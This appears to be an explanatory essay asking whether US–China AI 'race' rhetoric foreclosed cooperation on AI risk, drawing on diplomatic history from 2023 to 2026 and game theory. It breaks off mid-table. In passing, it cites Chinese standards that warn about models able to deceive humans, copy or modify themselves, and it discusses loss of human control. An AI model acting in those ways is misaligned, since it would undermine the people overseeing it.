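# Did US–China race framing rule out cooperation on AI risk?

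## Background: AI risk, the race framing and the people involved

The United States and China account for most of the world's progress in artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2017 American politicians, executives and researchers have often described that work as a race between the two countries. Critics of AI governance research, the study of how governments and companies should control AI, say that researchers with ties to national-security institutions helped to spread this description. They argue that once US policymakers believed it, an agreement with China on the dangers of AI became politically impossible. Others reply that Chinese policy, an older American hostility to China, US limits on chip sales or the difficulty of detecting violations would have prevented an agreement anyway.

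The dispute is counterfactual, meaning that it concerns what would have happened without the race framing. Foreclosing an agreement means removing a real chance of it. Making an agreement less likely, later or weaker is a smaller harm and easier to demonstrate. Agreements also differ in difficulty. From easiest to hardest, they are a joint statement, regular dialogue, an incident channel (a line for urgent messages when an AI system causes serious trouble), shared testing practice and a verified limit on AI development. Two governments might manage a joint statement even if they had no prospect of agreeing to a verified limit.

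### The risks the two governments share

In this debate, AI risk means large-scale harm from advanced AI through misuse, accident, military escalation or loss of human control. Misuse is the simplest reason to treat the problem as shared. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) pointed out that the leading American models had already found software vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades, and expected Chinese models to catch up soon. A criminal group can use such a model against a bank in any country, wherever the model was developed, so neither government can protect itself by policing only its own companies.

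Accidents and escalation are harder to separate, because one can lead to the other. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has warned that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* includes this warning in a May 2026 survey of Chinese opinion. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that military AI gives leaders less time to think in a crisis. They also argue that a state that fears falling behind may be tempted to automate decisions about nuclear weapons.

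The risk of losing control applies to more capable systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and Rendall and colleagues argue that far more capable systems could follow it quickly. Having built such a system would not protect a country if people lost control of it. Chinese official texts contain versions of this worry. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes security requirements from China's main cybersecurity standards committee that urge caution with any model that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. The same requirements also list content that undermines the socialist system among the main security risks, so the American and Chinese lists of dangers overlap only partly.

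In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far American and Chinese concerns about AI risk overlap. They read 44 government and company documents in the original languages, sorted passages by the risk each described, and graded the match between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak. Every major category of risk except privacy showed at least moderate overlap. This is useful evidence that officials on both sides describe AI risks in similar terms. It is weaker evidence of shared concern about catastrophe, since one of the areas of strong overlap was the ordinary concern that users know too little about the systems they use. Documents written for a domestic audience also cannot show what a government would give up to reduce a risk it names.

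Other states matter less because, as Siddiqui and colleagues note, the United States and China lead in AI investment, research and deployment. An agreement without either of them would miss a large share of the systems it was meant to govern. Singer adds that some protections, such as better security at biological laboratories, need every country to take part, but sees an understanding between Washington and Beijing as the foundation for them.

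### Race framing

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side must win. This is a stronger claim than saying that the two countries compete, because competitors, such as car makers, can prosper at the same time. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as an example of the narrative.

People who describe AI development as a US–China race mean different things by winning. Some mean building AGI first, because they expect the first country to do so to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology large enough to let it dominate all rivals. Others mean winning the market. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, who defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. A government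 that expects the first country to build AGI to dominate permanently has reason to refuse even sensible limits that might make it lose the lead. A government worried about market share has less to fear from a safety agreement, because it can regain share it loses.

Scholars tend to avoid calling the competition as a whole an "arms race". The main reason, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), is that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, whereas an arms race concerns particular weapons. Many prefer "technology race", while accepting that it could include an arms race in military AI.

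### Securitization

The critics draw, often without saying so, on securitization theory, which explains how political issues become security issues. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises. An ordinary political issue goes through public debate, budgets and the usual rules. To securitize it, a speaker with some authority declares that something with a claim to survival, such as the state, faces an existential threat, and asks an audience to accept measures that normal politics would not allow. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call this a "securitizing move", and the issue becomes securitized only if the audience agrees.

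An AI example comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 the commission recommended that the government create "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission is the speaker, American security is the threatened object, and the danger is that China gets to AGI first. The exceptional measure is a crash programme modelled on the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Congress is the most obvious audience. The recommendation by itself was a securitizing move, and its success depended on what Congress and the administration then did.

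The theory's weak spot is deciding when an audience has accepted a threat. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field, finds the 1998 book vague on this question and discusses a proposal to treat a change of policy as the sign of acceptance. But policies change by degrees, so people can still disagree about how much change is enough. The review also distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but got the vote he needed in Parliament. The audience that counts most for a US–China agreement on AI is likewise the one with power to act, so alarm in newspapers matters to the extent that it reaches a president, senior officials and, for some measures, Congress.

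Two recent papers apply these ideas to AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that a national-security framing turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival, which makes the case against regulation very hard to resist. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) offers a reason why some kinds of AI are easier to securitize than others. People who use a commercial product can compare an abstract story of danger with their own experience, while people without such experience are less likely to question it. AGI seems to be a case where nobody has that experience.

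The theory does not by itself prove the critics' case. Warnings about AI differ in whom they describe as threatened. Someone who says that AI endangers humanity is also asking for exceptional measures, but those may include an agreement with China, whereas someone who says that Chinese AI endangers America is usually asking for the opposite. Securitizing a rivalry need not end negotiation either. Nuclear weapons were clearly a matter of survival during the Cold War, yet the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent unintended detonations, as Siddiqui and colleagues recall. The critics therefore need to show that race framing had a stronger, or at least a different, effect on AI diplomacy than fear of Soviet missiles had on cooperation over nuclear safety.

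### The organisations

Security-oriented researchers are AI governance researchers who work through national-security institutions or use national-security arguments. Two of their main American institutions are the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, and RAND, a much older research organisation that has long advised the US military. The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) was a temporary federal body led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In its 2021 report, the commission urged higher military spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment.

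Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz that funds work to reduce global catastrophic risks, including those from AI. It has funded both CSET and RAND, which is why critics often treat AI safety and the security establishment as parts of one network. It is also the main funder of Transformer, as the publication discloses. Funding ties alone are a poor guide to what people believed, because the foundation's money has supported both criticism of the race framing and organisations accused of spreading it.

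Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety, is the name that recurs on the Chinese side. Siddiqui and colleagues drew their government documents from two sources, one of which was Concordia AI's 2023 survey of AI safety in China.

### Talks, chips and verification

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are official talks between governments. Track II dialogues bring together unofficial experts from two countries, such as scientists or retired diplomats, and Track 1.5 talks also include some officials. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that includes American and Chinese scientists, are Track II. Participants in such meetings can explore ideas that their governments have not endorsed, but they cannot commit their governments to anything.

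The export controls in this dispute are the US rules that, since October 2022, have restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Developers need very large numbers of these chips to train and run leading models, so a country that controls the supply can slow a rival without acting directly against its laboratories. Siddiqui and colleagues date the first semiconductor controls earlier, to 2020 under Trump, and count four expansions under President Biden. A separate Entity List names foreign organisations that need a Commerce Department licence to receive certain US goods. The controls make it harder to isolate the effect of race framing, because a Chinese official who distrusts American intentions may be reacting to speeches about winning, to the loss of the chips, or to both.

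Verification is how each party checks that the other is keeping an agreement. The need for it grows with the level of agreement. A joint statement requires almost none, and either side can test an incident channel by sending a message. A limit on AI development requires more, because a government that obeyed the limit while its rival cheated could fall dangerously behind. Inspectors can count missiles, but AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and present methods for measuring what a model can do are imprecise.

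When governments cannot check each other's claims directly, they look for a costly signal, an act the other side would be unlikely to take unless it had the concern it claims to have. Delaying a profitable product on safety grounds is stronger evidence of concern than a speech about safety, because the delay sacrifices profit.

### Chronology

- 2017: China's State Council publishes a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and Transformer dates American fears of losing a race from that year.
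- October 2022: The Biden administration imposes broad export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment.
- November 2023: Both governments sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk at a summit in Britain.
- November 2023: Biden and President Xi Jinping meet at Woodside, near San Francisco, where Fudan University places the origin of the official AI dialogue.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first government talks on AI, in Geneva.
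- November 2024: In Lima, Biden and Xi agree that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.
- May 2024 to May 2026: No second round follows Geneva, a gap that *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes as a "two year freeze".
- May 2026: Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start a new government dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
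- September 2026: A summit in Washington adds plans for an incident channel, as reported by Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
- November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and agree that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI, by the American account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

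## The argument that race framing closed off cooperation, premise by premise

Critics usually make the argument in pieces, and few of them defend all of it. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Security-oriented researchers created the race framing or materially spread it.
2. The framing changed US policy, or narrowed what American politicians could do.
3. That change, and not something else, made one or both governments refuse agreements on AI risk.
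4. Without the framing, an agreement was available.

The conclusion that these researchers' framing closed off cooperation fails if any one of the four premises does. If other people would have spread the framing just as widely, it may still have prevented cooperation, but the researchers are not to blame. The conclusion also fails if the framing changed nothing in Washington, if a government refused to cooperate for some other reason, or if no agreement was available. Someone who gives each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument only about 24 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

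Different evidence would refute each premise. The charge against the researchers would fail if they added little because executives and politicians were already telling the same officials the same story.

The claim about US policy would fail if officials chose their policies on other grounds, or if politicians could propose talks with China without political harm. The evidence is mixed. Transformer reported that when Senator Bernie Sanders shared a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. A week later, the two governments were reportedly considering official talks on AI. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which fits a government that defines winning as market share better than one set on reaching AGI first.

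Premise 3 is the hardest to test because it concerns motives, and governments rarely publish their reasons for declining a meeting. Evidence that Beijing had turned down similar agreements on subjects that nobody called a race would weaken it. Premise 4 would fail if either government would have rejected the terms even in a calmer political climate, or if neither could have checked that the other was complying. Chinese scientists' concern about AI gives premise 4 some support, though it doesn't show that their government would have offered to cooperate. Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), found that leading Chinese scientists began to worry about advanced AI around 2020. One of them, the laboratory director Wen Gao, co-wrote a paper on the risks of AGI in 2021.

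### The critics' essays

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) is the earliest and most cautious of the main essays. In it, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the race narrative from an actual race and considered the risks of both, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real events, such as China's announcement that it aimed to lead the world in AI. They also sought other descriptions of the rush to develop AI that might encourage collaboration.

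In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark attacked the "entente" strategy, under which democracies would develop AI quickly while denying chips to their rivals. He argued that this "virtually guarantees" that China will race too, and that both sides will cut corners on safety. He called the result a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark argued that both sides would lose massively in this one, whoever finished first, because people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it.

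Under Tegmark's alternative, each country would start by setting binding safety standards for its own companies, rather than by negotiating a treaty, and would hold back AGI until developers could show that they controlled it. He expects governments to do this out of self-interest and to harmonise their rules afterwards, as they did for medicines and aircraft. He therefore still thought cooperation was possible in 2024, which fits poorly with the idea that race framing had already ruled it out.

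Other critics reject "AGI realism", a position associated with the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which holds that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. They draw on securitization theory to argue that nothing in a technology determines which parts of it become security issues. Washington could therefore have singled out particular dangers, such as the unrestricted release of very capable models, without treating all AI progress as a threat. These critics concede that export controls and cooperation can coexist, since Western governments restricted military technology during the Cold War while working with Soviet scientists in space. In their view, the heated rhetoric around the controls does more harm than the controls themselves need to do.

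Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* goes furthest, concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). The "fiction" of the title is about China's aims, and Ó hÉigeartaigh still considers a lasting lead possible. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him calling it "plausible" that a leading country could one day hold its advantage indefinitely.

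He and Kristy Loke set out the evidence in a 2025 essay for The Wire China. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, its leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and there was no sign of a crash programme. The government wanted AI mainly for economic growth. This evidence is compatible with the ambition that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh noted in 2018, since a country can try to lead an industry without racing to superintelligence.

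This literature supports the full argument less strongly than it appears to. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote much of it, including the study behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work, so it contains fewer independent judgements than publications. The essays also rarely single out security-oriented researchers. Tegmark names both RAND and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Rendall and colleagues attribute much of the lobbying to the technology industry.

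### What "foreclose" would have to mean

Suppose an agreement would have had a 50 per cent chance without the race framing. If the framing cut that chance to roughly zero, it foreclosed the agreement, whereas a cut to 30 per cent would only have made agreement less likely. The framing delayed agreement if it led the governments to agree two years later than they otherwise would have, and weakened it if it led them to settle for vaguer terms.

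Most of the critics' wording fits these milder senses. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that the narrative "hamstrings" the prospects for cooperation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* says the arms-race story reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle". Some who want to race plan to delay cooperation. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Aschenbrenner proposed offering China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win.

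The answer also depends on the level of agreement.

| Level of agreement | Example | What it asks of each government |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 | Acceptable wording |
| Regular dialogue | The government talks that Trump and Xi agreed to start in May 2026 | Officials' time, and some political risk at home |
| Incident channel | The line planned at the September 2026 summit | Willingness to answer, and to admit an accident |
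| Shared testing practice | A common test, used in both countries, of whether a model can help make biological weapons | Disclosure of test methods and perhaps of a model's weaknesses |
| Verified limit on development | A cap on the computing power used to train a model, with inspections | Giving up a possible lead and letting a rival check |

Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration when race framing was already common in Washington, so the framing did not rule out joint statements. The 2026 plans also make it hard to argue that it permanently ruled out dialogue or an incident channel, although the channel is not yet working. It may still have ruled them out temporarily, since an agreement reached in 2026 does not prove that one was possible in 2024. It also remains possible that the framing ruled out shared testing and verified limits, but these agreements face the most other obstacles,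 so it is difficult to attribute their absence to the framing.

### How a story about a race could start one

The main mechanism the critics propose is a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. For example, American officials might wrongly believe that China is racing to AGI, restrict its access to chips and speed up their own programme. Chinese officials could not be sure that the motive was defensive, so they would expand their own programme, and the Americans would take this as proof that they were right. Both governments would then be in a race that neither wanted.

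Race framing could also weaken advocates of AI safety inside China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. The remark is relevant evidence for premise 3, but it comes from one person and does not show that any official changed position.

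Two of the critics, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, did not think in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a race to AGI was under way, despite the change in rhetoric. A year later they and Rendall still saw no clear sign of China racing, and warned only that it might feel compelled to start. If they are right, the prophecy of a race has not yet fulfilled itself, and it cannot explain why agreements failed in 2024 or 2025. The critics need a simpler explanation for those years, either that Washington held back because it believed in the race, or that American rhetoric put Beijing off talks without pushing it into a race.

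Whether a false belief can start a race also depends on what each government would gain by racing. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) compares AI to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Everyone does best when all cooperate, but a hunter who expects the others to leave should hunt a rabbit too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates.

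The table gives illustrative payoffs to the United States, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). China's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed. The last column represents Tegmark's suicide race.

| What the two countries do | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Suicide race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| US races, China holds back | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| US holds back, China races | 1 | 1 | 1 |

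Let *p* be the probability American officials assign to China holding back. In the stag hunt, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one half. An official who puts *p* at 0.6 should hold back, but if a think-tank report lowers her estimate to 0.4, she should race. Chinese officials who see this will lower their own estimate of American restraint and race too, as the report predicted.

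In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the same sum makes holding back worth 1 + 2*p* and racing worth 2 + 2*p*, so racing is better by one point whatever the official believes about China. Even well-founded trust would not have produced an agreement, so a false story about Chinese intentions could not have prevented one. To cooperate, the governments would have needed inspections and penalties. Players who meet repeatedly can sometimes sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate later, but if a race ends in permanent dominance, the loser may have no chance to retaliate.

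The self-fulfilling argument is strongest if AI is a stag hunt, which Babic and Wong only partly establish. They point out that many people can use the same model at once, and that both countries gain from trade and from avoiding mistakes that lead to conflict. This is persuasive about AI as a product, but it doesn't address the fear of a decisive strategic advantage, which by definition only one country can have. Race framing might also change how officials see the payoffs. An official who comes to believe in a decisive advantage ranks getting ahead alone above mutual cooperation. This swaps the top two numbers in the stag hunt column, so the official now faces a prisoner's dilemma.

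In the suicide race, holding back is never the worse choice, so Tegmark can rely on each government's self-interest without requiring them to trust each other. But his payoffs depend on loss of control being close to certain. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Officials who think like that still face a prisoner's dilemma. The dispute over race framing is therefore partly about what advanced AI will do, and better relations between the two governments would not settle that.

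### Rival explanations

Technology companies, which had money at stake and access to officials, may have spread the race story without much help from researchers. American politicians may already have been hostile enough to China to resist cooperation on AI however anyone described it. Chinese leaders may avoid security talks with the United States for their own reasons.

Beijing may also have been responding more to Washington's actions than to its rhetoric. The obstacles that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves list in The Wire China include the export controls, the addition of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to the Entity List, and the exclusion of Chinese institutions from the international network of AI safety institutes.

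Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that AGI itself is poorly suited to traditional arms control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) offers a structural explanation, that the enormous potential returns tempt every powerful actor to see a race. In most of the simulation games it reports, states competed through companies. This is suggestive, but players who had already heard the race story may have been influenced by it.

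Export controls are an alternative to the critics' explanation only if Washington would have imposed them without the race framing. If officials imposed them because they feared that China would reach AGI first, then the framing did its harm through the controls, and Chinese resentment of them is evidence for premise 3.

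## What the two governments discussed and agreed in 2023 and 2024

Serious official contact on AI risk began in November 2023, when the chip controls were a year old and race framing was common in Washington. The two governments still reached several agreements by the end of 2024.

### Bletchley and Woodside

The British government invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, over objections from within the governing party. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked her successor Rishi Sunak to withdraw the invitation. Sunak answered that a serious strategy required at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. It was one of 28 countries that, along with the European Union, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

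A Singaporean commentary, RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), took American and Chinese support for texts like this one as a sign of common ground. That seems fair, although the declaration imposed no specific obligations. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, including the United States but not China, agreed with AI companies to test new models before release. This was the first practical arrangement for measuring the danger described in the declaration.

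Two weeks later Biden and Xi met at Woodside and, according to the White House, affirmed the need to bring together government experts from both countries to address the risks of advanced AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalled in a PBS interview, *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), that he had prepared the proposal with his Chinese counterpart. Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, also appeared serious about an emergency line for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Sullivan told the paper that Xi and Wang were convinced "at a conceptual level" but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected the process to take a long time.

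It did start slowly. Wang and the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, agreed only in April 2024 to hold the first meeting.

### The Geneva meeting

American officials set narrow terms before the talks. Martina and Hunnicutt (2024) quoted one in Reuters as saying that the talks would not promote "any form of technical collaboration" and that US technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation". The same official complained that China's use of AI often undermined American and allied security. A second official hoped to find out whether some rules could suit all countries. The White House publicly promised only an exchange of views on how each government understood and addressed the risks of advanced AI.

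The delegations met on 14 May 2024 at a Geneva hotel. Roughly nine officials from each side talked for seven hours, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the science, industry and planning ministries, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

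Each government then published a readout, a short official summary of the meeting. The table compares the American text with the Chinese one, which the newsletter Geopolitechs published in the original Chinese and in translation.

| Point | US readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Subject | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | Risks of AI, global governance and other concerns |
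| What AI should be | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "Beneficial, safe, and fair" |
| What AI is for | Sustainable development in developing and developed countries | Economic and social development |
| Global governance | Continue to build a global consensus | A widely accepted framework, with the United Nations in the leading role |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (China) | US "restrictions and pressure" in AI |
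| Next step | Keep lines of communication open, as part of managing competition | Carry out what the presidents agreed at Woodside |

The two texts describe the purpose of AI and the qualities it should have in such similar terms that either delegation could have accepted the other's wording. They differ in substance on global governance. China wanted the United Nations to lead, while the Americans named no institution. A later comparison, Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, adds that Beijing objects to a small group of countries writing the rules, while Washington seems wary of firm terms such as "rules" and "standards".

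The two sides' complaints got most of the attention at the time, and AP's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024) opened with them. The complaints were about different things, so neither delegation was answering the other. The Americans did not define misuse in their readout, but the later Geopolitechs comparison suggests that they probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese objected to policies that the Americans had already declared non-negotiable. The translation makes the meeting sound slightly more harmonious than it was, because it says the two sides discussed "other issues of mutual concern" when the Chinese phrase is closer to "other issues of concern to each side".

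Neither government mentioned nuclear weapons or loss of control in its readout, but the Japan Times reported that officials from both sides stressed a shared wish to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer. A subject's absence from the readouts therefore does not show that nobody raised it.

### Why the delegations talked past each other

Four people who were in the room described a worse meeting to the Los Angeles Times than the readouts suggest. They said the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese treated worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. This account appeared two years later and describes American disappointment, so Chinese participants might tell it differently. The high hopes are also hard to reconcile with the briefings before the meeting, and RSIS wrote a week after it that both countries had set low expectations.

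The choice of delegates was part of the trouble. Singer writes that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. This is broadly right about the delegations' leaders but less accurate about the rest of the Chinese delegation, which included several of the country's AI regulators.

Project Syndicate's August 2024 essay *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* finds the explanation in Chinese domestic politics. It says party leaders would not leave international AI talks to engineers or company executives, and saw the meeting as being about relations with the United States first and AI second. On this view, the Chinese were bound to resist separating AI risk from the two countries' other disputes, including the one over chips. The essay also reports that many Chinese experts suspected Washington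 of using safety talks to keep China in second place.

It is unclear whether the Chinese were sincere in dismissing loss of control. Sullivan thinks they were. He believes Chinese leaders were less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming, so extreme risks seemed abstract to them and not very relevant to how China was using AI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that they were so uninterested in AGI or so unaware of its dangers. He told the Los Angeles Times that China was not behind the United States by strategic choice.

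If Sullivan is right, the delegation had little interest then in an agreement on extreme risk, and softer American language would not have created one. Remler's view leaves more room for bargaining, since a government that understands a danger may pretend otherwise to get something in return. But the Chinese wanted access to chips in return. Singer says a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax its controls in exchange for stronger Chinese safety commitments, was rejected in 2024, and he thinks it should be rejected again.

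### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two governments made more progress at the UN General Assembly in New York, where neither had to give anything up. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, which did not cover military uses. In July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution, which is a stronger form of support than letting it pass.

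The American resolution used the vocabulary of safety that US officials took to Geneva, while the Chinese one addressed developing countries and called for a "non-discriminatory" environment for AI. That phrase can easily be read as a complaint about chip restrictions, but the United States co-sponsored the resolution anyway, four months before a presidential election. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, so the United States gave up little by doing so. Even so, the exchange of sponsorships is hard to reconcile with the view that race framing had made public cooperation with China on AI politically impossible by 2024.

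### One sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House readout (2024), they agreed that humans must keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) uses the same words for the nuclear commitment and very similar words for the military one. The governments had evidently agreed on the wording, which they had not done in Geneva.

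The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes it more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which also includes the sensors, warning systems and communications a leader relies on. A military could comply with the sentence while using AI to judge whether an incoming attack was real. The presidents did not define human control or provide any way to check it.

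Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of either country handing its nuclear weapons to AI. He warned instead, in a briefing transcribed by the White House (2024), that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything". The two governments' statement on AI and nuclear weapons was meant as a first step.

American officials had wanted this commitment for some time. In a June 2023 speech reported by the Deccan Herald, Sullivan proposed a global accord requiring a human in any decision to use nuclear weapons. The State Department publicly pressed China and Russia on the point in the weeks before the Geneva talks. In September 2024, China declined to endorse a document with similar language from a military AI summit in Seoul. When a reporter in Lima asked what had changed since then, Sullivan said he couldn't speak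 for Chinese decision-making. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that Beijing put the nuclear line in the last sentence of the main body of its readout, which may reflect some lingering reluctance.

In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. A month later, he told PBS it took "nearly a year". Either is a remarkably long time to negotiate a principle that almost nobody disputes. The difference between the two figures hardly matters, since the Lima meeting came a year and a day after the one in Woodside.

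Sullivan gives two reasons. The first is that Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. He told the Los Angeles Times that they see any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". The second is that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China would expose a difference with Russia by agreeing with the United States.

Neither reason has much to do with race framing. The Russian one would have applied even if no American had ever described AI as a race. The suspicion of a trap is more ambiguous, because a Chinese official who hears that America must win has more reason to distrust an American proposal for restraint. But Sullivan presents this scepticism as a general feature of Chinese security policy, and it has a longer history outside AI. He also helped design the chip controls and still defends them, so he has little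 incentive to say that American policy made his own diplomacy harder.

Sullivan openly describes AI as a race. In the 2026 article he writes that he worked to keep America ahead and that the contest for leadership would only intensify, and he argues that this is why the two governments must talk. A senior official could evidently believe in the race and still spend a year negotiating with China. Critics can reply that the negotiations produced only one sentence of agreement.

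The dispute over chip controls, which had soured the talks in Geneva, was still unresolved when the two presidents agreed on nuclear weapons in Lima. In the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Lima meeting, Xi condemned "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. Biden defended the policy at the same meeting.

### The second round that never met

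After the Geneva talks, both governments said they wanted to continue them. China-US Focus reported that in June 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, suggested the two governments could exchange information on how they were aligning advanced AI with human values. This went further than the terms officials had set in May, but it was still an offer to exchange information rather than to work together.

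At a press conference after his meetings in Beijing in late August, Sullivan listed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks" among the subjects discussed (White House, 2024). According to the Chinese release, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, the two sides agreed to arrange a second round, which was a firmer commitment than Sullivan described. Neither government gave a date, and the round did not take place before Biden left office in January 2025.

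Neither government appears to have explained publicly why the meeting did not happen. In August both were still telling the public that they intended to meet, which is evidence against the simplest versions of explanations based on race framing, chip controls or Chinese foot-dragging.

Timing alone may explain why there was no second round. The first took six months to arrange after Woodside, and fewer than five months, with an election in the middle, remained between Sullivan's visit and the end of Biden's term. But a second meeting should be easier to organise than a first, because the officials already know each other, and either government could probably have found a date if it had thought the matter urgent. Sullivan's remark that the Chinese saw AI talks as a long-term process is consistent with the delay, but he did not give it as the reason, and the Americans may also have been distracted.

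The reason the talks did not resume after January 2025 is somewhat clearer. Sullivan says that he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue and found them "far more laissez-faire" and not particularly interested. His description suggests a dislike of regulating technology more than a desire to win a race. RSIS had warned in May 2024 that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. Both governments said they wanted another round during the first eight months of the two years without a meeting, before the US administration changed.

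### How far the agreements went

The table places the results on the five levels of agreement.

| Level of agreement | Result by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
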